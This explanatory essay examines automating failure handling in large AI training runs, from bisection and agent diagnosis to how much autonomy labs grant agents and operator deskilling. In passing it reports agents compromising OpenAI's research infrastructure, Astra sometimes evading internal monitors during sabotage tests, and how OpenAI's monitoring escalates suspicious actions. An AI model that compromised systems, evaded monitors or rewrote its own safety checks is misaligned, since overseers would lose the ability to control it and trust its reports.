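Bisecting also works on any hardware. Suppose a run worked last week, and engineers have made 100 changes since. They test a version with the first 50 changes, see whether it fails, and keep halving the range that must contain the bad change. Seven tests are enough to find it. But if the fault appears only once every 1,000 steps, each test takes about 17 hours, and the search takes five days.

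Suspecting the latest change is another durable habit, though it can mislead engineers. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update that stopped itself at 1:14 a.m. because too many machines had restarted badly. The machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them, but Vashishtha's team first assumed that the update had broken them. The team changed the check to leave out machines that were already unhealthy, and the update continued. The engineers corrected their mistake by comparing each machine with its own earlier state, but it also helped that they already knew about the hardware fault that had caused the hang.

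Textbooks and public code explain most of the methods that stay useful over time, so language models have already learned them. Apart from knowing a company's standards and people, much of what an experienced engineer contributes is knowledge of particular products, which becomes outdated.

### Chips that outsiders rarely see

Companies that design their own chips have experience that few others can get. According to Patel and Nishball, the only chips that companies were successfully using for frontier-scale runs in August 2025 were NVIDIA's H100 and H200 and Google's TPUs. Google has published how often hardware interrupted Gemini 2.5's training and how its software responded, but outsiders see few of the individual faults. Google's engineers can also ask the chip's designers what an odd reading means, which is probably harder for NVIDIA's customers.

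*MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes a training chip that Meta designed and has begun using. The chip is for models that rank and recommend content, and it has network hardware built in. In an ordinary GPU server, an engineer can test whether a network card is faulty by swapping it, but that test presumably won't work when the network hardware is part of the chip's package.

A model that learned from public text will know little about how new chips fail, as will an engineer who has just arrived from another company. GPT-6 Astra's strong results at writing kernels for OpenAI's own chips suggest that a model can cope with unfamiliar hardware when it can measure the results of its attempts. Secrecy about chip faults, like secrecy about incident records in general, hinders outsiders more than a company's own agents.

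### Who learns a new chip faster

Both sides of the automation debate can use this turnover as evidence. Those who expect late automation argue that an AI system's training data always describes the previous machines. A company needs months to collect and label a new chip's faults, and by then it may be installing the next one. NVIDIA (2026) published training benchmarks for its next rack, Vera Rubin, in November 2026, only 15 months after Patel and Nishball found no large runs on GB200. *What Comes Next*, a post by the cloud company CoreWeave, describes Vera Rubin's trays as cable-free and its NVLink as able to route around faults, so some of what Meta learned about GB200 connections may not apply. Those who expect late automation also argue that the worst faults arrive with new hardware, when records are fewest.

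People who expect early automation reply that human experience goes out of date just as quickly. Suppose a chip generation lasts 18 months and engineers need 12 to learn its faults. They then know the machines well for only 6 months, whereas an agent that learned the faults in 3 months would have 15. A model can also read a chip's manual without having trained on the chip's records, and it can run small tests day and night.

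The strength of this reply depends on what slows learning down. Nobody can study a fault before it happens, and many fixes have to come from the manufacturer. New chips also tend to have little documentation, which reduces the advantage of reading quickly.

But new hardware produces examples of faults much faster than mature hardware does. On 8,000 of Meta's GPUs, a fault that causes 1% of interruptions would occur ten times a day if there were 1,000 interruptions a day, and engineers could be fairly sure within about seven hours that a fix had worked. At 11 interruptions a day, the fault would occur once every nine days, and engineers would need almost four weeks to be as sure. Examples are therefore scarcest on mature machines, although the early examples often lack reliable labels.

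Companies can also wait before using a new chip for their largest training runs. In August 2025 they were still using H100s, H200s and TPUs for those runs, so many of the GB200's early faults presumably occurred in smaller jobs, where a wrong diagnosis does less harm.

### Microsoft's agents on unfamiliar hardware

Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (December 2025) is the closest thing to a test of these arguments. It describes software for training on "early-life" accelerators, chips so new that many of their faults had no defined error code. Microsoft doesn't name the manufacturer. At first, jobs on more than 1,440 of these chips typically failed after 2.67 hours. Llama 3's training run failed about as often on around ten times as many chips.

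Ordinary rules handle the faults that Microsoft's engineers already understand. For unknown faults, the team designed a group of language-model agents that work as follows:

1. Monitoring software notices that a job has become slower than in its earlier runs.
2. One agent proposes where to look, such as the network.
3. A second agent writes code that scores each machine on how far it differs from the other machines and from its own past.
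4. A third agent names a machine if the evidence is clear, and otherwise sends the first agent back to look elsewhere.
5. The system removes the machine and checks whether the job recovers.

The comparisons in the third step are the durable kind, so the agents need little experience of the chip.

Another group of agents turns a solved fault into a detection rule. One proposes the rule as code, another runs the code and fixes errors, and a third tests the rule on held-out data and rejects any version that is less accurate than the last. Microsoft tried this on a memory error whose message could mean either a user's programming mistake or broken hardware. After three rounds, in under an hour, the agents had a rule that distinguished the two by combining the message with memory readings from each machine.

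In another case, a job on 2,048 chips stopped because its calculations produced invalid numbers, and the error had already spread across the cluster. The agents first suspected seven machines, then used older logs to narrow the list to one. Removing that machine confirmed the diagnosis.

The cluster's results improved quickly between March and July 2025:

| | March | July |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failures that software recovered from alone | 43% | 98% |
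| Average time to recover a job | 2.5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Longest large job without a failure | 24 hours | 80 hours |

These gains came from ordinary rules and automatic testing of machines, perhaps helped by improvements in the chips. They aren't evidence for the agents, which engineers were still using offline rather than on the live system, according to an appendix to *SIGMA*. The numbers are also small, since 98% would fit 45 failures out of 46. Microsoft reports two successes for the agents but doesn't give the share of cases in which they flagged the wrong machine.

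Language models did make one useful contribution to the training run by helping engineers find two causes of slowdowns that the team hadn't known about. Data left in memory by earlier jobs forced the operating system to clear space at random moments, and Python cleared unused memory at different times on different machines. Fixing both raised average throughput from 85% to 98% of its peak. Neither problem was specific to the new chips, so this is good evidence for the early view's claim that general knowledge carries over to unfamiliar hardware.

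People still did the on-call work, the physical repairs and the slowest diagnoses. Microsoft lists three failures that took 4, 11 and 14 days to diagnose. The first was a numerical bug in a kernel, which wasted less than an hour of training. The other two came from mistakes in the model's design and settings, and one wasted 15 days. The new chips made such mistakes harder to trace because engineers couldn't easily rule out the hardware or its software.

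Microsoft responded by running each part of the model on both the new chips and an established platform before training, and investigating any part whose results differed too much. A program can do this on any new chip if the company still has older chips it trusts. After the team adopted these checks, a 75-day run had only one stability problem. A separate check on the size of the model's parameters revealed the problem at step 6,000, well before it would have caused a collapse at about step 30,000. The team fixed it by changing how the model spread work among its parts.

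## Whether labs will let AI agents control their most expensive runs

Microsoft's diagnostic agents narrowed a fault on 2,048 chips to a single machine, but Microsoft's engineers still kept them off the live system. A company might do the same with a much better agent, so an agent may be able to fix a flagship run long before anyone permits it to try. One wrong action can set the run back by days, and the company may prefer to lose a little time at every failure while a person checks the agent's proposal.

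### The break-even accuracy

Suppose a run has stopped and an agent proposes a fix. The engineer on call would need 20 minutes to wake up, read the evidence and approve it. If the agent acts alone and is right, the run gains those 20 minutes. If it is wrong, for example because it restarts training with a bad setting that nobody notices until morning, the run loses 10 hours. Letting the agent act alone saves time on average if:

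accuracy > time a wrong action loses ÷ (time a wrong action loses + time a right action saves)

Here that is 600 ÷ 620, so the agent must be right more than 96.8% of the time to save time overall. An agent that is right 19 times out of 20 would slow the run down, because its 19 good decisions would save a little over six hours in total and its one bad decision would lose ten.

On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the 20 minutes are worth between $43,000 and $100,000, and the 10 hours between $1.3 million and $3 million. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell racks. At Patel and Nishball's price of $3.1 million per rack, each GPU costs about $43,000. If the hardware lasts four years, 100,000 GPUs cost about $120,000 an hour, and electricity for the chips adds roughly $10,000 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.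 The higher estimates assume renting the GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour, which would cost $300,000 an hour.

The 96.8% threshold assumes that the engineer never makes a mistake. If the engineer makes the same ten-hour mistake 2% of the time, the agent needs to be right only 94.8% of the time. But very rare disasters can matter more than the ordinary error rate. An agent that is right 98% of the time saves the run an average of 7.6 minutes per action. If one action in 1,000 also destroyed a week's work, the run would lose another 10 minutes per action on average, which is more than the agent saves. A lab can't rule out a one-in-1,000 risk by watching a few dozen incidents.

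Even an agent's ordinary error rate takes a while to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent is right more than 96.8% of the time, a lab would need to see it handle 92 cases in a row correctly. A run on 100,000 GPUs would have 92 failures in little more than a day, but existing software already handles most of those. At Llama 3's rate, failures that need significant manual work would come only about every three days, so collecting 92 would take nine months.

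### Making mistakes cheaper

Engineers use "blast radius" to mean the damage that one action can do. A company that runs a website can limit this damage by trying a change on 1% of its servers first. This is harder in a large training run, because a faulty kernel in one replica soon affects the parameters in all of them. Meta's newer design lets one replica drop out while the rest continue. This limits the damage from mishandling a machine, but an error in the calculation can still spread to the other replicas.

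Labs can still reduce the cost of many mistakes, which lowers the accuracy an agent needs. The table applies the formula to invented but plausible examples. The last column gives the number of cases in a row an agent would have to get right for a lab to be 95% confident that the agent is accurate enough.

| Situation | Time a right action saves | Average time a wrong action loses | Accuracy needed | Flawless cases needed |
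|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 minutes | 10 hours | 96.8% | 92 |
| Trial on spare machines first | 15 minutes | 65 minutes | 81% | 15 |
| Recent checkpoint, mistake noticed at once | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 56% | 6 |
| Action that takes 5 minutes to undo | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 20% | 2 |

The trial in the second row takes 5 minutes and catches 90% of wrong actions. It would miss problems that appear only on the whole cluster, as some of BLOOM's hangs did. The checkpoint row combines a 10-minute recovery with 15 minutes of repeated work. This assumes someone notices the mistake quickly, because a run loses ten hours of work if an error goes unnoticed for ten hours, however often it saves. The agent should also not be able to delete or overwrite the checkpoint.

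Software doesn't always need to be very accurate for a lab to let it act without approval. Most of the machines that ByteDance's recovery software removes after a hang are healthy, but ByteDance lets it remove them without approval because engineers can test them and return them to service. By the same reasoning, a lab could let an agent replace machines from the first day but not let it change the learning rate.

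### Degrees of control

The most cautious arrangement is to let an agent only read and advise. AMD's *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* describes something close to this. An agent such as Claude Code works inside a container, a closed-off software environment, and examines running, hung and failed jobs. The engineer starts new jobs from a separate terminal outside the container. A bad diagnosis can still waste the engineer's time, but it can't stop a run unless the engineer acts on it.

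With approved actions, the agent prepares a fix and a person decides whether to apply it. Aixia's *The agent that watches our trainings* describes an agent the company built because it had more training runs than people could watch, with up to 40 models running at one site. The agent takes some actions itself and waits for approval before taking others. The runs are small, so a mistake on one would cost far less than a mistake on a flagship run.

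A lab can also let an agent take any action on a fixed list without asking for approval. Conventional software often works this way. Torc, a job-management tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, runs a set recovery script when a job fails with a known error code, and tries at most three times. It can set aside jobs with unknown errors for an AI agent to classify. This suits a language model's abilities, but it gives the model the cases it is most likely to get wrong.

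An agent with full control could run any command, including one that changes the code or settings of a live run. No lab has said that it allows this on a flagship run. TeamDay's *OpenAI Codex Lead on Building Sora Android in 18 Days*, a summary of a podcast, describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex as "on-call for its own training runs", but its examples are writing infrastructure code and catching configuration mistakes in code review, which an agent can do without controlling a run.

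Deciding when to call a person is also a form of control. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude responds first when the company's system for testing and releasing code fails. Claude reads every relevant alert and uses written rules to decide whether to page the on-call engineer or let the problem wait until morning. On a flagship run, wrongly leaving an alert for eight hours could cost almost as much as the ten-hour mistake above.

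Another program can also do the approving. Codex has a check called Auto-review, which can refuse an agent's actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often models caused unintended harm in computer tasks chosen to provoke it:

| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Auto-review prevented about four-fifths of Sol's failures but only a quarter of Astra's. The mistakes a better agent still makes may be the hardest for any reviewer to recognise. If so, auto-review would help least with the agents that labs most want to use it on. Because OpenAI chose difficult tasks, these percentages are a poor guide to how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary operations.

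### Azure's repair agents

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, already lets agents repair parts of its AI supercomputers. QCon AI's *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (2026) announces a talk on these agents by Diego Iruretagoyena, a Microsoft AI engineer. A year earlier, each new cluster required more people to work through written procedures. Central software now manages GPU capacity across Microsoft's US data centres with nearly constant human effort, and AI agents handle routine failures.

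The announcement names four safeguards without defining them, but their usual meanings are fairly clear. A closed action set limits the agent to a fixed list of commands. Evidence grounding requires it to support each choice with actual readings. Under graduated autonomy, engineers approve the agent's actions at first and stop as its record improves. Escalation asymmetry presumably makes it easier for the agent to hand a case to a person than to act alone.

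Suppose a GPU in such a system starts reporting memory errors. The agent might be allowed to run a test, restart the machine, take it out of service or call an engineer. It proposes taking the machine out of service and cites the error log and a failed test. The software would reject the proposal if no test had failed. Engineers approve the first twenty removals, find all of them justified and let the agent make later ones without approval. When a whole row of machines reports errors at once, the agent calls an engineer, because the cause could be the power supply, in which case removing the machines would not help.

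The asymmetry makes sense because an unnecessary call takes perhaps half an hour of an engineer's time, while a wrong action on a flagship run can waste ten hours on 100,000 GPUs. An agent that called someone whenever it was uncertain would still save a lot of work, provided it could detect its own uncertainty.

Iruretagoyena also plans to discuss how to measure whether an agent deserves more autonomy. The break-even formula suggests measuring this separately for each action. A good record of restarting machines is little evidence that the agent would choose the right checkpoint after the loss starts to rise. Trusting it to choose a checkpoint also requires far more evidence, because a mistake does more damage.

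Azure's example shows that a large company will let agents act on expensive hardware, at least for routine repairs. It is weaker evidence that labs will let agents control flagship runs. Much fleet maintenance involves one machine at a time, often after a job has stopped using it, so a wrong action may idle only a few GPUs. The announcement gives no error rates and doesn't mention agents changing a large run in progress.

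### What supervising Astra's training meant

OpenAI has made the strongest public statement against the idea that labs will keep AI away from their flagship runs. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher who spoke at the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, said Astra was the company's first model for which earlier models had a major role in supervising training. It was also the first that OpenAI pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Axios reports the claim about supervision with "significant" in place of "major".

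Neither article explains what the models did. OpenAI's launch post and the training section of Astra's system card don't mention it. Other OpenAI publications suggest some possibilities.

The models may have watched for technical problems. OpenAI sorted the work its researchers gave to coding agents and found that the agents' monitoring of runs grew noticeably between January and August 2026. It measured this work in tokens, and token counts show that agents were reading about runs but not whether they could stop or change one.

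They may instead have watched how Astra behaved. During reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks with tools and sometimes takes actions it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system that detects such actions. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. This work could naturally be called "supervising", but it doesn't involve broken chips or slow kernels.

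Clark's statement would also be true if models restarted the run and adjusted its settings by themselves, but no published evidence shows that they did. The statement does establish that OpenAI gave AI systems some important role in its largest run. If those systems could read live data from the run, OpenAI had already accepted some risk of leaks and bad advice. A model can do a great deal of useful supervision with read access alone.

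### OpenAI's restrictions since July 2026

OpenAI says that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Those are the largest decisions, but agents could still do a lot of the work between them. For example, an agent could restart a run every day for three months without deciding whether the company should train the model.

OpenAI's response to a security failure is better evidence of reluctance. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays".

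Some of the new rules conflict with giving agents control. OpenAI is reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that are always in force, and isolating jobs from one another so that one compromised program can't reach the rest. An agent that operated a run would need some power over thousands of machines at any hour. A lab could grant it permission for one action at a time and then withdraw it, but some system or person would have to decide on each request.

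OpenAI also has people decide whether to stop suspicious activity. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) calls this pause automatic, but OpenAI describes people carrying it out. Astra's system card likewise says that the monitoring pages people who can stop the work.

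Anthropic gives its software more freedom, but for a narrower action. According to Fortune, its tool automatically blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. Cost may explain much of the difference. Ending one task by mistake wastes a few minutes of computing, while pausing a run on 100,000 GPUs for half an hour costs $65,000 to $150,000.

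Deliberate misbehaviour would also invalidate the break-even calculation, which assumes that mistakes are accidents and that somebody will notice them. An agent that concealed a bad action could turn a 25-minute loss into a much longer one. Astra did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests of whether models stay within their permissions. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Labs therefore have a reason to keep checkpoints and logs where an agent can't alter them, even if its ordinary error rate is very low.

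### The price of waiting for people

Competition, however, pushes labs to let agents act without approval, because expensive chips sit idle while people respond. A 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs with a serious failure every three days would have 30 failures. Waiting 20 minutes for approval each time would add up to 10 hours, or $1.3 million to $3 million of computing. A single ten-hour mistake would cancel that saving, so an agent acting alone would come out ahead only if it handled all 30 failures correctly.

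How much a lab gains from an agent that acts alone also depends on how quickly its people respond:

| Time a person takes to approve a fix | Accuracy the agent needs to act alone |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99.2% |
| 20 minutes | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 76.9% |

The first row describes a lab that always has an engineer on watch, assuming the engineer still knows the run well enough to judge the proposal. The last row describes a company where nobody is awake to respond. NVIDIA's *NMC Autonomous Job Recovery User Guide* says that manual recovery often takes hours, while NVIDIA's automated tool usually needs only minutes. Small companies therefore have more reason than the leading labs to let an agent act, and they have less to lose from each mistake.

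For a leading lab, 10 hours is about 0.5% of a 90-day run. A rival that removed human approval entirely would finish about 10 hours sooner, which seems too small an advantage to pressure other labs into doing the same. After the July failure, OpenAI accepted a two-week pause in some of its training, more than 30 times as long as those 10 hours.

That pause may have wasted less computing time than its length suggests, because the GPUs could do other work. When OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra again on 7 August, the number of GPUs working on Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning jobs it analysed fell by 59.2% in the following week. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Astra-class work had therefore been using about a quarter of the GPUs, and total use fell by only about 2%. Restrictions are easier to accept when the hardware can do something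 else. But a company can't easily find other work for 100,000 GPUs during a 20-minute wait for approval, so switching to other work hardly helps with short pauses.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination because he doesn't want the matter left to each company's incentives. Common rules could reduce the pressure on labs to drop human approval. On these figures, though, that pressure comes less from approving repairs to a flagship run than from approving work that happens far more often.

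Labs will probably give agents control of smaller experiments first, because each takes little compute to repeat and nobody can approve every restart on thousands of small jobs. OpenAI's researchers ran more of these experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The agents would build up a record, and engineers would get used to relying on them. But that record would not include the failures that appear only at full scale.

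OpenAI has already accepted AI work that nobody had read, on a project where a mistake would have been expensive. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman describes the last month before a deadline for Jalapeño, the company's own chip. A model had improved the design, and the team knew the result was correct. They let the model continue rather than spend the month working out what it had done. When they read the changes afterwards, they found improvements from their own list that they would never have had time to make.

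Brockman says that such trust is acceptable when there are enough guardrails, and that people must remain accountable for the system. OpenAI had written the chip's design in a form that programs could verify, so the team could trust the result without following the reasoning. Engineers can check some actions on a training run similarly, for example by confirming that a replacement machine passes its tests. They can't check a new learning rate or a decision to roll the run back three days this way, because the only full test of either is to continue the run.

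## What happens to human operators when most of the work is automated

An engineer who approves an agent's repair has to know the run well enough to tell whether the repair is good. Engineers learn this largely by making repairs themselves, and automation leaves them fewer to make. Chemical plant operators and airline pilots had the same problem decades ago, and Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of it.

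### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers may automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to. The operator gets the remaining tasks, and the designers may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

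One of these tasks is taking over when the automation fails. Operators learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and they forget what they rarely use. An experienced operator who has watched a computer run a plant for years may be a beginner again, yet taking over during a fault requires more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills.

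The other task is monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where little happened. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Operators also have difficulty checking the computer's decisions, because the company installed it to make better decisions than they do. A good control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

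Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people.

### Five incidents out of a hundred

Some of this applies only weakly to large training runs. Unlike a plane in flight, a run can stop and wait, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had time. Waiting is expensive but not catastrophic, so slow reactions matter less for training engineers than lost knowledge does.

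Suppose ten engineers share 100 incidents a month, and software begins resolving 95 of them, which is within the range that ByteDance and Microsoft report. Each engineer would go from handling ten incidents a month to one every two months. If a newcomer needs to handle 60 incidents before working alone, training would take ten years instead of six months. The remaining incidents are also poor ones to learn on, because a beginner who has never seen an ordinary network timeout can't tell when one is unusual. If everyone followed every investigation, a newcomer would see 60 incidents in a year, but the team would lose some of the time that automation had saved.

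Google's handbook on running large services describes a chore that helped train new staff. One infrastructure team used to hire someone every few months, about as often as it opened a new cluster. New hires learned how a service worked internally by setting it up in the new cluster. When a company automates a chore like this, it also has to find another way to teach new hires how the service works.

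Unlike plant operators, training engineers write much of the recovery software themselves, which teaches them how the cluster fails. They will lose this advantage if AI takes over writing the software.

An engineer woken by an alarm at night also doesn't know what the run has been doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An approval that takes 20 minutes in total leaves little time for that. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) reports a survey in which 41% of 101 infrastructure and operations staff wanted AI to help with this first stage of an incident by working out which services a fault affected and what had recently changed. The staff also insisted that people approve changes to live systems. Those wishes conflict somewhat, because an engineer who relies on the AI's account of an incident is less able to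 notice when the AI has misunderstood it.

### Fewer hours without less dependence

Automation can greatly reduce the hours people work without making a company less dependent on them. Suppose the 95 easy incidents take 30 minutes each and the five hard ones take 10 hours each. Together they take 97.5 hours a month, and automating the easy ones saves almost half of that. But the run still stops at every hard incident until a person solves it, so if the engineers all left, the company would be stuck at the first one.

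Automation can increase a company's dependence on skilled people. Google says many of its services couldn't keep running for long without automation, because they outgrew manual operation long ago. A training run that fails every 18 minutes has 80 failures a day, too many for a team to handle by hand for long. If the recovery software breaks, the company needs people who understand both the software and the cluster.

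In one such failure at Google, engineers had left the first disk unused on the machines of a very large database to make it faster. A year later, a program treated the unused disk as a sign that a machine held no data, and it erased the whole database. Google could recover because it had live copies. But to explain the loss, someone had to know about both the old setting and the new program's assumption.

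AI agents can reduce the hours engineers spend running a system more than they reduce its dependence on those engineers. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair Microsoft's Azure cloud network. They resolve more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types, in minutes instead of hours, while people still handle new and unusual failures. The system gets some of its repair procedures from recordings of engineers resolving incidents. Once engineers stop handling a type of incident, they no longer produce recordings of it, so the agents have to learn from their own results.

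Malik's criteria for giving agents more autonomy include how often people override the agents' decisions. Engineers who can no longer spot bad decisions would also override few of them, so agents could gain autonomy because their reviewers had got worse. The other criteria, such as how often the software has to undo a repair, would catch some of these cases but not a wrong repair that seems to work.

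### The update that stopped itself

The firmware update that led to Vashishtha being paged at night shows what a person can still contribute. The update had been moving through the fleet for six days, one zone at a time, when the software halted it and sent the page, as designed. But the software had wrongly identified the update as the cause of problems on machines that were already stuck.

The engineers recognised that the fault was in the check, corrected it and finished the update nine days later. Less experienced engineers might have undone a good update, leaving the fleet without its fixes, or switched off the check, so that it couldn't stop a bad update later.

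An agent could probably have found the explanation by comparing the machines' health before and after the update and searching the records of known faults. Changing the check is harder to delegate, because a safety limit is of little use if the agent it restrains can rewrite it. After the repair, the same situation should no longer page anyone, so the next engineer on call won't get to learn from working through it.

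In another of Vashishtha's cases, new firmware lowered the power limit on each chip. It passed every test of the individual parts, but a standard training benchmark became 5% slower and failed its speed check. The firmware team had expected the slowdown and accepted it, but nobody had told the people responsible for the check. The mix-up wasted three days, and more measurements would not have helped because the missing fact was another team's decision.

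### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. Only two ever practised with all the automation off, yet the group could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well. Their thinking skills were weaker. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 avoided every significant error.

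The researchers then secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, and made three instruments go wrong:

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings were false | 16 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots were better at noticing that something was wrong than at working out what it was or limiting the damage. Fifteen eventually diagnosed the airspeed fault, but 15 had also followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Diagnosing a training run is almost entirely this kind of mental work, so the finding is a bad sign for engineers who get little practice.

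The study had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill these pilots had lost. It does suggest that pilots monitor a flight less closely on autopilot. The researchers asked the pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew without the autopilot or its guidance. The pilots whose thoughts wandered most also had the most trouble with the airspeed fault.

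### Doctors and programmers who work with AI

Evidence on AI itself is newer and more mixed. Some doctors now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors by Budzyń and colleagues. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. The doctors may have lost some skill, but a change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

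*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of procedures in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors' skill may drop while they are using AI for other patients and recover after they stop using it. If so, engineers on large training runs are more like the Polish doctors, because the software keeps handling routine incidents while the engineers work on the hard ones.

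A randomised trial gives stronger evidence about newcomers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group scored about four points lower, and the gap was largest on debugging questions. The assisted group also wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The trial lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o, an old model, so it doesn't show what happens over years of working with agents.

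AI doesn't always harm beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. This may be because the AI draws a box around a growth, which shows trainees what to look for, while they still do the examination themselves. A new engineer, by contrast, learns nothing from software that repairs a cluster overnight unless the engineer reviews what it did.

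AI companies show signs of a similar change. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code. One said junior colleagues asked them fewer questions because people now ask Claude first. The survey recorded opinions and didn't test anyone's skill.

### Drills with injected faults

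Companies could keep engineers in practice by breaking test jobs on purpose for them to fix. The computing is cheap. A four-hour drill on 64 GPUs costs about $770 at $3 per GPU-hour, so a weekly drill for each of ten engineers would cost about $400,000 a year, as much as renting 100,000 GPUs for 80 minutes. The bigger drawback is that each engineer would lose half a day a week. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) discusses economic models that treat such skill as an investment: a firm gives up some output now so that people can step in when the AI fails.

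In 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after faulty airspeed readings led the automatic system to hand control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* notes that the accident report listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes. Aviation industry guidelines now recommend that pilots regularly practise flying by hand.

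Drills help only if engineers can apply what they learn to real failures. Seven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study said their airline training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. For engineers running a training cluster, that would mean drills with varied faults and misleading alarms, including some in which nothing is wrong.

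Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the real process for part of each shift. On a flagship run, if a repair takes 20 minutes longer by hand, the delay can cost $100,000. Engineers could instead do routine repairs by hand on small jobs, where the delay costs almost nothing, though they wouldn't see the failures that occur only at full scale.

### Agents that explain themselves

An agent could also teach engineers by explaining its evidence. Malik's agents write an explanation of each repair. Reading the explanations for a month's 95 repairs, at five minutes each, would take an engineer about eight hours, a sixth of the time that automation saved. Engineers would learn from them only if the explanations are accurate and engineers keep reading them after months in which nothing was wrong.

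Explanations seem to help people who use them actively. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, assisted programmers who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% or more on the quiz. Those who had the AI write or fix the code averaged less than 40%. These groups had two to seven people each, and the more curious programmers may have chosen to ask more.

An explanation can also stop an engineer from thinking of alternatives. Nolan (2023), in a talk for engineers who run large services, advised that software should explain its actions and let people explore the details, but avoid strongly suggesting causes. A diagnostic agent would find it difficult to follow this advice, because its job is to suggest a cause. As a compromise, the engineer could write down a guess before seeing the agent's answer. The engineer would get some practice, and the company would learn whether its people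 could still diagnose faults unaided.

### If AI soon does the rest

Another reply is that the problem is temporary. Deseret News (2025) raises the question of why it matters if workers forget a skill they will never need again. If agents can handle the hard failures within a year or two, engineers who learned to fix them by hand will still be around to do so until then, and nobody will need to train their successors.

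This reply depends on the gap being short. It may be short for software bugs, since GPT-6 Astra already solves most of the bugs in OpenAI's debugging test. There is much less evidence that it is short for intermittent hardware faults. New chips also make the engineers' old experience less useful. Someone who repaired H100 servers by hand for years may never have made a routine repair on the racks that replaced them, because software handled those repairs from the start.

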